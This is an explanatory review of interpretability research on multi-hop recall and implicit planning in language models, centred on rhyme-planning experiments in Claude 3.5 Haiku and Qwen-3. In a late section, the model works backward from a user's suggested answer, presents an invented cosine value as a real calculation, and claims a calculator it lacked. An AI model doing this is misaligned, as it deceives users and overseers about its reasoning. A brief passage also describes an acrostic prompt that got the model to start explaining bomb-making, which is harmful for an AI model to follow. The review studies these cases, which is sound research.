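Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hop-by-hop route has a weight of 0.7 and each hop succeeds 70% of the time. The direct route has a weight of 0.3 and is right half the time, so it contributes 0.15. For a two-hop question, the hop-by-hop route contributes 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34, and the direct route supplies 30% of the total. For a four-hop question, the hop-by-hop route contributes 0.7 × 0.7⁴ = 0.17, and the direct route's share rises to 47%. This assumes that direct recall doesn't get worse as questions get longer, which may not be true.

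To test whether the early answer matters, Liu and colleagues added noise to the first entity and recorded the resulting activations. They inserted these into a normal run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer changes at the end of the question lowered that probability more than changes at the first entity did, especially on longer questions. The early-layer changes at the end of the question had a much smaller effect in Llama 3.

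That fits poorly with the explanation, because the inversion in the averages for four-hop questions appears in Llama 3 but not in GPT-J. So the model in which the answer appears early seems to depend less on those early layers. An answer that Patchscopes can read at layer 4 may have little effect on what the model writes.

The results still show that models don't always resolve the hops in layer order, unless Patchscopes is very misleading. A model may follow the hops in sequence on most two-hop questions and recall some answers directly, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. Back-patching can't show which account is right, because Liu and colleagues argue that it works by strengthening early recall of the answer, while Biran and colleagues argue that it gives the model a second chance to look up a fact.

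### One bridge entity, two different questions

A model that really uses a bridge entity should use the same representation to answer different questions about it. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a test of this on Gemma 2 27B. The prompts are puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the model must infer from the examples that it should give the capital of each city's country. The answer is Ottawa, and the prompt mentions neither Canada nor the word "capital".

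The researchers took the model's activations on puzzles that match universities with telephone calling codes and inserted them while the model solved puzzles that match cities with capitals. For example, the first puzzle might end with a Swiss university, whose answer is 41, and the second with a city in Britain. If the activations represent Switzerland, the model should answer "Bern", which was not the answer to either puzzle.

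Changing a single pair of attention heads made the capital of the inserted country the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and moved it into the top ten at least 73% of the time. Before the change, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. This partly answers the objection that the features inserted in the Texas swaps might simply promote a particular capital. Here the activations came from a puzzle about calling codes, so there is no obvious reason they would promote "Bern" unless later steps used them as a representation of a country.

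The same circuit was weaker and noisier in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which was also much less accurate. In the larger model, both the circuit's importance and the model's accuracy increased with the number of examples in the prompt. The way a model answers two-hop questions may therefore depend on how clearly the prompt establishes the task, as well as on the facts involved.

### Accuracy when models must answer immediately

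How often models succeed depends heavily on the questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research combined facts that models already know but are unlikely to have seen together, and required an immediate answer. One question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. A model that guessed among elements 60 to 90, because most famous people die between those ages, would be right about 3% of the time.

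The table compares these results with rates calculated from the number of questions Liu and colleagues sorted into each category. The rates from Liu and colleagues include only questions where the model knew every fact.

| Model | Released | Questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J 6B | 2021 | MQuAKE | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | MQuAKE | 59% | 41% | 41% |
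| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | Redwood Research | 31% | 7% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | Redwood Research | 60% | 34% | – |

Llama 3 8B's two-hop score is almost twice that of Claude Opus 4, a far stronger model. This is probably because MQuAKE's questions cover more familiar combinations of facts, a model can answer some of them by a shortcut, and the rates exclude questions where the model lacked a fact. So there is no single rate at which models combine facts, and figures from different question sets shouldn't be read as a trend.

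On Redwood Research's set, Gemini 3 Pro answered about twice as many two-hop questions as Opus 4 and almost five times as many three-hop questions. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. These models all date from 2025, so their scores may not reflect what the best models can do now.

### What meaningless extra tokens add

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34% when the prompt included 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 4 5" and so on). These filler tokens contain no information about the question.

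Brauer, Verdun and Marks found the same effect in two large open-weight models in July 2026. In one task, the models had to work out a name, such as that of Haryana's capital (Chandigarh), and give its final letter. With filler between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3 improved from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2 from 69% to 75%. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because the second hop involves spelling and a guess at a common final letter will sometimes be right.

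Filler gives the model more positions to work in at once. Unlike a chain of thought, it doesn't let the model perform a longer sequence of steps, because information still has to pass through the same layers to get from the question to the answer. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because attention gives each position access only to itself and earlier positions, so the question couldn't affect what was computed there.

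Brauer and colleagues tested what DeepSeek V3 computes at filler positions by giving it chains of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in earlier layers. With filler, they appeared in the same order but spread across the extra positions. Liu and colleagues found this order to be unreliable for facts. The results may differ because the model has to compute these values from the prompt and can't recall the answer directly.

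The researchers also showed that the model uses what it stores at the filler positions. In 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different intermediate values, they copied what attention reads at those positions from one problem to the other. The copied problem's answer rose from a typical rank of 236 to 15. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but gave the copied problem's answer in only 6% of cases, so the filler positions hold part of the computation and the model gets the rest from elsewhere.

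In another task, DeepSeek V3 had to add two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon. It was right only 21% of the time without filler and 24% with it. In the wrong answers with filler, both atomic numbers were still readable inside the model but their sum was not, so the model had retrieved the two facts but failed to combine them.

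## What counts as planning in a model that writes one token at a time

When Claude 3.5 Haiku works out Texas as a step toward answering "Austin", it computes something it doesn't write down, but planning requires more than that. People plan when they work out which actions will lead to a goal, and in what order to take them. A language model's only actions are the tokens it writes, so it plans only if its representation of a later word influences the words that come before it.

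### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen turn this idea into two conditions. Suppose a model has read n tokens and will later produce t, which may be a token or a concept. The model plans for t if it has an internal representation of t that does both of these things:

- It causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. This is forward planning.
- It causes the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning words that prepare for t and fit it. This is backward planning.

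Requiring k to be greater than 1 rules out the next token, which every language model predicts anyway. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model plans forward if a representation of "accountant" at the word "is" causes it to write "accountant" after the article. It also plans backward if the same representation causes it to write "an" instead of "a".

Maar and colleagues use the same two terms but define them more loosely. For them, forward planning means creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of later "goal" tokens. Backward planning means using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They call planning successful if the representations help cause the goal tokens and the tokens in between make the goal more likely. If w stands for the words that the model writes with the plan, and w′ for the words it writes without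 it, the last requirement is roughly

P(goal | w) > P(goal | w′)

These definitions allow for planning that fails, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's conditions describe only planning that works. The two would therefore class some cases differently:

| Case | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers can read a later word inside the model, but changing its representation has no effect | No planning | Forward planning, but unsuccessful |
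| The representation causes the later word and changes the words in between, but these don't make the later word more likely | Forward planning only | Forward and backward planning, but the backward part is unsuccessful |
| The words in between make the later word somewhat more likely, but would suit many others | Probably forward planning only | Successful forward and backward planning |

In an example of the last case, a model writing a story introduces "a small, curious fox". Hanna and Ameisen doubt that "small, curious" is evidence of backward planning, since many animals can be small and curious. But those words do make "fox" more likely than "elephant". If a representation of "fox" caused the model to write them, writing them would count as backward planning under the looser definition. Researchers who agree about what a model does can therefore disagree about whether it plans backward.

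The definitions also differ in how broad the goal can be, though this matters little in practice. A "property" of a later token can be as broad as its rhyme family, while "a specific token or concept" suggests something narrower. But Hanna and Ameisen also treat rhyme sounds as possible goals when they study couplets.

### Reading a future word inside a model

Earlier studies looked mainly for information about future text, without testing whether it influenced the words in between. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover several upcoming tokens from a single residual stream vector in GPT-J 6B. For example, the model's next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New", and they tested whether they could also recover "York" from the vector at "in".

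The best method moved the vector to the end of a short artificial prompt, trained for this purpose, and let the model continue from there. At the best layer, this recovered the token after the next one more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens. Accuracy ranged from 26% when the model was less than 30% confident in its prediction to 95% when it was more than 90% confident.

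Pal and colleagues did not call this planning. "York" is easy to predict after "New", and their test supplied the correct next token before having the model predict the one after it. Moving the vector shows that it can help the model continue in a new setting, but not that the model relied on it in the original text, where all the earlier words were also available. The experiment also didn't test whether "York" influenced the choice of "New".

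Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, drew a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. They trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything, to predict six properties of the whole response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice answer would follow an explanation
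- whether an answer would be correct
- whether the model's stance on a claim would match the facts

The probes did better than chance on all six properties, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues treat any such success as response planning. But a prompt can largely determine these properties without any planning by the model. A harder mathematical problem usually takes more steps, so a probe can predict the number of steps just by detecting how hard the problem is.

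Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They asked models to continue a story with one sentence introducing a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, their probe predicted which of four animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to that animal, and most kept the original one.

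So what the probe read at the last token usually didn't determine the animal. The intervention was more effective in Llama 3 8B, the only one of Dong and colleagues' models that Hanna and Ameisen tested, but its effectiveness was still below 10%. The intervention changed only one position, so it can't rule out a plan that the model stores elsewhere in the prompt.

A newer way to measure how far ahead a model's computation reaches also shows only correlation. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), researchers compressed a model's computation on the text so far into a short code and measured how much information the code shared with each later token. When the text followed a formal grammar, the code was informative mainly about the next few tokens. In path-finding problems, it was also fairly informative about later ones. How far ahead the code is informative evidently depends on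 the task, but the model may not have used that information.

### Information that turns out to be useful later

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compared two explanations for why a model's activations contain information about future tokens. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes whatever helps with the present token, and later tokens happen to need the same information. For example, a "baking" feature could help a model write "flour" now and "oven" later, even if the model computed it only to predict "flour". Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes information for later tokens even if it doesn't help with the present one.

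Ordinary training can encourage pre-caching, because it rewards storing information at one position that improves predictions at later ones. Wu and colleagues removed this incentive through "myopic" training, in which the error at one position can't change how the model computes at earlier positions. They then measured the cost:

myopia gap = loss of the myopic model − loss of the ordinary model

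The first experiment used a task that requires pre-caching. A two-layer model reads a series of random numbers x. At some positions it must output the current number, and at others the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. It never needs sin(10x) for the current number at the current position. The ordinary model computed it there anyway and used it at later positions, while the myopic models did little or no better than a model that always answers zero.

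On ordinary text, the gap was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of using earlier tokens, which suggests that small models rely mostly on breadcrumbs.

Pre-caching mattered more in larger Pythia models, up to the largest tested, which has 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues continued training existing Pythia models instead of starting from scratch, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2.

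*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports further evidence for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2. The researchers trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one. Features with higher pre-caching scores contributed less to these predictions than features that help with the immediate token. They conclude that the ability to look ahead doesn't come from implicit planning. However, they trained the maps on a broad collection of text, so a mechanism active only in rhyming verse, for instance, would have little effect on the result.

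The distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs also differs from the distinction between planning and not planning. In the sine task, the model stores information for later, but that information doesn't shape the outputs in between, so the model isn't planning backward. Conversely, a representation of "accountant" at the word "is" helps the model predict the next token, "an", so even myopic training would encourage the model to compute it. Backward planning always helps predict the present token in this way, because the later word shapes that token. A small myopia gap is therefore weak evidence against backward planning.

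### Improvising a rhyme

A model that chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the last word of a couplet could pass a test for forward planning. Suppose the first line ends in "wing", and researchers change the representation of its sound from "-ing" to "-ight". When the model reaches the end of the second line, it uses the changed representation to choose "light". The early representation has caused a specific later word, although the model didn't use it until the end.

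Only a test for backward planning can distinguish planning from improvisation. Such a test checks whether the rhyme also shapes the middle of the line. Hanna and Ameisen describe a rhyming mechanism in the larger Qwen-3 models that is close to improvisation, because these models usually retrieve the rhyme sound only near the end of the second line.

A model could also attend to the first rhyme word at every step. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, although what they copy usually affects the output only near the end of the second line. This can still count as planning, even if the model never selects a new word in advance, because neither definition depends on how often the model uses a representation. If the sound of "wing" steers the model towards words that lead to an "-ing" rhyme, the model is planning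 backward, even if it hasn't yet selected "sing" or "king".

Such a model plans for a sound, which is a weaker claim than saying it plans for a particular word like "rabbit". To support the stronger claim, researchers would need to replace one candidate word with another that has the same sound and show that the middle of the line changes to suit the new word.

The same question arises over longer stretches of text. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which a prompt nudges a model towards a wrong answer, and the model writes a chain of thought that justifies it. They argue that the model must represent the answer internally before it writes the justification, which would be planning over many sentences. But the suggested answer is still in the prompt, and the model could attend to it at each step, so the behaviour doesn't show whether the model formed a separate representation of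 its conclusion at the start.

### Hard cases for the definitions

Hanna and Ameisen show that a model's output can be predictable without being planned. Their example is a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. If the model only adds 2 to the last number each time, a probe could still correctly predict many future tokens, but changing an early representation of "6" would have no effect.

But a representation of "count in twos" would cause the model to write 6 and the 4 that leads up to it. That representation is a rule for producing each number in turn, and doesn't represent 6 as a goal. So it matters what a representation is about, as well as what it causes.

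In writing "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model could meet one condition without the other. It may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. But the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so the representation probably doesn't cause that word, and there would be no backward planning. The classification is the same under both definitions, and Wu and colleagues would call this pre-caching.

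"An accountant" raises a different problem. If the model stores the phrase as a single unit, "an" is only its first piece, like the first fragment of a long word. Taken literally, the two conditions would count writing a stored phrase as planning. For example, a representation of "New York" could cause both "New" and "York", and "New" prepares for "York". The definitions therefore need an exception for stored phrases, and the boundary won't always be clear.

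Hanna and Ameisen reply with another example, the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model should continue with "is 1". The model must work out the number before it can choose between "is" and "are", and they consider it much less plausible that it stores "is 1" as a unit. They also amplified features for words like "accountant" while models were writing unrelated stories. The models often wrote the word but less often put "a" or "an" before it, which we wouldn't expect if the features represented the whole phrase.

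### Whether fixed computation rules out planning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is the question of whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A program can eventually confirm any theorem that follows, but it may search forever if the theorem doesn't, so no fixed time limit is enough for every case. But a language model answers yes or no after the same amount of work, however hard the question is.

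A model can spend more computation on harder questions by writing a chain of thought, though Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this changes the original task. Writing a chain of thought also doesn't show that a model can plan implicitly, since implicit planning by definition takes place in activations and not in the text.

They also cite poor results on planning problems. In Blocksworld, a task about rearranging stacks of blocks, GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 problems without an example to follow. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, it solved only one. Renaming doesn't affect conventional planning software, so they suspect that the model was retrieving approximate plans from memory. These results come from models available by 2024 and don't show how well later models do. They also concern plans that a model writes out, rather than the internal representations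 involved in producing a rhyme.

Maar and colleagues accept that the argument applies to implicit planning but reply that models may still plan in simpler, heuristic ways. People also have limited planning abilities, yet they plan ahead when they speak. Writing rhyming verse doesn't seem to require much either, since programs built with relatively simple tools could already do it.

This reply works because the argument about constant time shows only that no fixed amount of computation can solve all problems of arbitrary difficulty. It doesn't rule out solving easy ones. To rhyme, a model needs a few candidate words and a learned tendency to choose words that lead to them. It can also spread the work over several positions, as Wu and colleagues' model did when it computed each sine in advance.

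The two sides also mean different things by planning. Kambhampati and colleagues mean assembling actions into a plan that can be carried out, even when one step interferes with another. A learned link from "accountant" to "an" is enough to meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, provided that the link depends on a representation of the later word. The model doesn't have to compare alternatives or check that a plan will work, so it could meet these conditions and still fail at Blocksworld.

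## Rhyme words chosen before the line is written: Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers then traced how it arrived at "rabbit". Maar and colleagues call this the first study of implicit planning in poetry generation.

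The researchers expected the model to improvise the second line. The line has to make sense and also rhyme with "grab it", so they predicted two parallel paths, one for the meaning of the text so far and one for the sound, that would meet only at the last word. The model would then choose "rabbit" because both paths supported it. The researchers write in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, that they had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

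### Two candidates at the line break

The graph for "rabbit" didn't look like that. An important part of it was at the newline, the token for the line break, which the model processes before it writes any of the second line. The main path was:

- the "it" that ends the first line → features for rhymes with an "eet", "it" or "et" sound
- these rhyme features → features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break
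- "rabbit" and "habit" → "say rabbit" features at the last token before the rhyme
- say rabbit → the output "rabbit"

Other groups of features promoted earlier sounds of a possible ending, such as the "ab" in "grab".

The "rabbit" and "habit" features seem to be the ordinary ones for those words, and the researchers found no features specific to planning. They suggest that the model represents a word it might write much as it represents a word it reads. The line break is also a plausible place to store planned words. The researchers often found features for harmful requests on the newline after a user's message, and they cite earlier work in which newlines between paragraphs held information about later paragraphs' topics.

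### What happened when the candidates changed

Lindsey and colleagues changed the features at the line break in two kinds of experiment. In one, they kept the second line up to "His hunger was like a starving" and recorded how the model finished it. In the other, the model wrote the whole second line, 500 times for each intervention.

| Change at the line break | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word of a fresh line |
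| --- | --- | --- |
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, gift 1%, bit 1% |
| Suppress both and insert "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
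| Suppress the "it" sound and insert an "ee" sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

When researchers fixed the beginning of the line and suppressed "rabbit", the model nearly always wrote "habit", even though a starving habit makes little sense. So the second candidate was available, and the model could choose it even when it didn't fit the meaning of the line. With both candidates suppressed, no ending had a probability above 7%. The most likely endings look improvised. "Crab, it" rhymes with "grab it", and a rat is an animal that could plausibly be starving.

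"Jaguar" and "cobra" fit the line's meaning, because both animals can starve, but neither word rhymes with "grab it". Suppressing the rhyme sound therefore removed the rhyme constraint but not the constraint on meaning. Inserting the "ee" sound produced "chimpanzee", which fits the meaning and has the new sound. On their own, these results are compatible with the model choosing the last word only when it reaches it.

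The fresh lines show that the model had several candidate words at the line break and had not settled on "rabbit". Without any intervention, "rabbit" was the third most common last word, after "habit" and "it" (as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it"). The graph's list of candidates also seems incomplete, because suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" still left 30% of lines ending in "it". Suppressing "rabbit" alone made "it" more common and "habit" less common, so removing one candidate doesn't simply promote the other.

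### Words in the middle of the line

To test whether the planned rhyme influences the words leading up to it, the researchers traced how the model chose "like" in "His hunger was like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that typically precede comparisons such as "like a". The "rabbit" features therefore contributed to the choice of "like", three words before "rabbit" appeared.

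The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed along with it, which is the study's most direct evidence of backward planning. "A powerful" could introduce many other nouns, but it suits "habit" much better than "like a starving" does.

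The experiments with "green" also fit the idea that the model normally uses the middle of a line to prepare for the end. When the model could write the whole line, 73% of its lines ended in "green", such as "freeing it from the garden's green". When the line was fixed as far as "starving", the three most likely completions all ended in "green", but their combined probability was only 41%, even though the researchers had inserted the feature three times as strongly. Two of those completions added a noun before "green", which made it fit a little better. The comparison is rough because less likely completions may also have ended in "green".

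Some of the other changes in these lines probably have nothing to do with planning. Lindsey and colleagues published six example lines from the experiment that suppressed both candidates, and all six begin with a lower-case word that starts with "de", including "delighted", "debating" and "delicious". The example lines without an intervention begin with a capital letter. A plan for the end of the line would not explain this difference, so the intervention probably also disturbed the choice of the next token. The inserted "green" feature also affected more than the line's ending, since "green" appears in the middle of "debating whether it was green or red".

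### Twenty-five more poems

Lindsey and colleagues also inserted the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. If they tested both words once in each poem, that would be 35 successes out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%.

One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and the model's original second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". When the researchers inserted "green", the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and when they inserted "rabbit", it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new ending rhymes with "light", so the inserted word overrode the rhyme scheme, but the words before it lead up to it naturally. Other lines are less convincing, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude,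 where the inserted word fits the grammar but not the sense. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the researchers may have counted close synonyms.

The 70% figure measures how often the line ends with the inserted word. It doesn't estimate how often the model plans, because an insertion might work just as well in a poem for which the model had no plan of its own. A closer estimate is that the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that in the other half, the dictionary may lack features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. Their data don't show which explanation is right, and they don't say how many poems they investigated or how they chose them.

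Another case in the same study suggests that tracing doesn't find a plan behind every word. A user asked the model to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make it. The model wrote "BOMB" and started to comply before it refused. In the graph, separate paths promoted the individual letters, and nothing represented the whole word before the model wrote it. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model didn't refuse at once because it had not formed the whole word before writing it. As with the poems, such a representation could still exist in features missing from the dictionary.

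### From these results to a plan

The claim that the model planned its rhyme depends first on the features at the line break representing particular words, and the evidence for this is good. The "green" feature, which the researchers found in a different poem, is active on that word in various contexts and even on misspellings of it. Inserting this feature produced "green", and suppressing the "rabbit" feature made "rabbit" rare, while "habit" still appeared.

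These features must also be active because of the coming rhyme. A line about a carrot could bring rabbits to mind even if the next line didn't have to rhyme, in which case "rabbit" would be a topic rather than a planned ending. That is a less likely explanation for "habit", which has no obvious connection with carrots. When the researchers suppressed the rhyme-sound features, the activity of both candidates fell below 10% of its usual maximum. Constrained patching may have guaranteed some of that drop, as it can for any direct effect in the graph, but the model's endings also changed, which is independent support. The topic probably matters too. Anthropic describes the candidates as on-topic words that would rhyme, which suggests that the model already combines meaning and sound at the line break, much earlier than the researchers had expected.

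In both kinds of experiment, changing the candidate rhyme words at the line break changed the last word of the line, usually to the one the intervention favoured. This causal link satisfies the condition for forward planning, at least under these interventions, even though the model had not settled on one candidate.

There is less evidence linking the planned word to the middle of the line. It consists of the trace of a single word, "like", the change to "a powerful habit", and the lines that the model rewrote. This evidence shows that backward planning can happen in this model, but gives little indication of how much of an ordinary line depends on such planning. The researchers describe the forward and backward planning they found as basic forms, and ask how the model could represent more complex goals, since it can't have a separate feature for every possible plan.

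### Objections to the poetry result

Lindsey and colleagues used very strong interventions. They suppressed features by multiplying their activations by −10 or −15, compared with −2 in the Dallas experiments, and inserted features at 5 to 15 times a maximum activation. As with Texas, the experiment therefore can't show whether the model would have written "rabbit" if the feature had merely been absent.

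General damage to the model is still an unlikely explanation for endings as specific as "habit" and "chimpanzee", and the weakest insertion produced the highest rate for "green". But the published results include no test close to natural strength, and the strange "de" words show that the interventions had side effects. We know that these features can steer a line, but not how much they contribute without intervention.

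Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that results of this kind often rest on one hand-picked feature per condition. In one small open-weight model, he found that inserting a different feature for the same rhyme changed the measured effect by about four orders of magnitude. The results from the 25 poems partly address this concern for Haiku, since the same two words, "rabbit" and "green", worked in many contexts, but they don't show that other words would work as well.

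Lindsey and colleagues repeated the "green" intervention at each token of the couplet in turn, and it worked only at the line break. Jacopin separates three claims that this result might support: that only one position is effective, that this position is the line break, and that the model stores a plan there. Having only one effective position is weak evidence of planning, because a model that improvises could also have just one, right before the last word. Haiku is unusual because its effective position came six words earlier.

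Inserting the "green" feature nearer the rhyme had no effect. If the feature simply promoted its own word wherever it was active, inserting it just before the last word should have worked at least as well as inserting it at the line break. The null results therefore favour the view that the model looks up its candidates at the line break. They may also partly reflect the method, because if attention patterns were fixed as usual, a change at one token could affect later tokens only through heads that already attended to it. The published comparison covers a single poem.

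Only one couplet received the full analysis. Like the Dallas prompt, it was a success chosen for publication, and outsiders can't examine the model. Early results differ on whether the finding extends to other models. Hanna and Ameisen could redirect rhymes in the larger Qwen-3 models, while Jacopin could reproduce only the first of his three claims in models with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

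### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a second case in which a target shaped the steps before it, this time in a written chain of thought. A user gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it gave the value as 0.8, which leads to exactly 4.

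The graph suggests that the model derived 0.8 from the user's suggested answer of 4. Features for "4" came from that answer, and features for "5" came from the problem and from the model's own words "Multiplying this by 5". Together with features for dividing by 5, they activated a group that represents 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which then promoted the digit 8. So the model worked backward from the suggested answer to the cosine that would produce it, then presented that number as the result of a calculation.

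Suppressing any of these groups weakened the ones after it. Suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8, and suppressing either of the last two groups made the model less likely to begin its answer with an 8.

The researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on features. They changed the answer the user suggested, and the model consistently wrote a chain of thought that ended at the new answer. In a similar problem with √0.64, which the model can solve, it always worked out that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer whatever the user had suggested, though it sometimes second-guessed itself. This comparison is important because the cosine is about 0.755 with the angle in radians, so someone who checked only that number might have taken 0.8 for careless rounding.

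When the user suggested no answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph for that response showed no sign of a calculation, and the model seems to have guessed. The suggested answer therefore determined which number the model invented, rather than only making it more willing to invent one.

Lindsey and colleagues treat the couplet and the cosine as two examples of working backwards from a goal, but the examples support different parts of the claim about planning. The model had to come up with "rabbit" itself, whereas the user supplied the 4, so the cosine case is no evidence that the model forms its own goals. But it is a clearer example of a goal determining an earlier step, because 0.8 is 4 divided by 5, while many different phrases could lead to "rabbit".

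The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find in the cosine problem, and they acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial. An auditor looking for invented reasoning in ordinary use would usually have no such guess. Their graph also doesn't show why the model used the suggested answer. The researchers suspect that features for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may direct the model's attention to that answer, but they can't test this with their method.

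## Planning and model size: feature circuits in open-weight models

The rabbit couplet comes from a single proprietary model, so it can't show whether planning depends on model size. Hanna and Ameisen investigated this in Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. They traced five versions with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer. They also recorded the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter version, but had no transcoders for it. In the traced models, planning one word ahead became much more common as size increased, but planning several words ahead was rare even in the largest.

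### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen began with three tasks in which the next word has to agree with the word after it. In each task, one of the two possible forms is rarer.

| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation | Rarer form | How often models chose the rarer form when it was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" | an accountant | "an", 105 of 458 examples | Never at 0.6B and 1.7B, more often at 4B and 8B, over 80% at 14B |
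| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | is 1 | "is", 80 of 360 examples | Seldom at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, always from 8B |
| el/la | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | el pulpo (the octopus) | "la", 188 of 411 examples | More often with size, but never above 60% |

The two smallest models always wrote "a", which gets 77% of the a/an examples right without planning. They didn't fail for lack of knowledge, since on the is/are task every model gave the right number when given the right verb. The smaller models also gave the right number after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models were much less likely to do this, because after "is" they tended to write 1 regardless of the correct number.

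In the 14B model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for accounting and for words that begin with "acc" are active at "is", the last token of the prompt. They activate features that promote "a" and "an", which raise the logit for "an". As in Haiku, the model seems to represent the planned word with its ordinary features for that word.

To test this beyond a few graphs, Hanna and Ameisen classed features as planning features if they were active at the last token and either promoted the planned word (or its first few letters) or had that word in five of the ten texts that activated them most. They set these features to zero where a model had produced the right article and multiplied them by five where it had produced the wrong one.

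Removing the features made a correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because "a" is the default and the model needs information about the coming word only when it has to depart from that default. In line with this, more of the graph's total influence flowed through planning features when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed to.

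Amplifying random features instead didn't improve the answers, but random features are a fairly weak control. A better test would be to replace the planned word with one that needs the other article, such as "banker", and see whether the article changes.

Hanna and Ameisen ran an experiment of this kind in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "one loaf of bread". They wrote ten prompts that call for different measure words, then suppressed the planning features in one prompt and inserted those from another. The success rate generally rose with model size, from 20% to 52%, although ten prompts is a small sample.

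### Whether "accountant" merely resembles "an"

An "accountant" feature could promote "an" in a simpler way. The direction it adds to the residual stream might happen to resemble the output direction for "an". If other features already favoured both "a" and "an", a small boost to "an" would be enough to decide between them, and the model would need no mechanism for working back from the noun to the article.

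The direct-effect test described earlier addresses this objection by freezing every other feature. With those features frozen, removing the planning features did less damage on the a/an task, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. So the effect depends heavily on intermediate features, presumably including those that promote "a" and "an". The result is less clear in Chinese, where freezing the other features only halved the effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that a feature for the noun promotes them directly.

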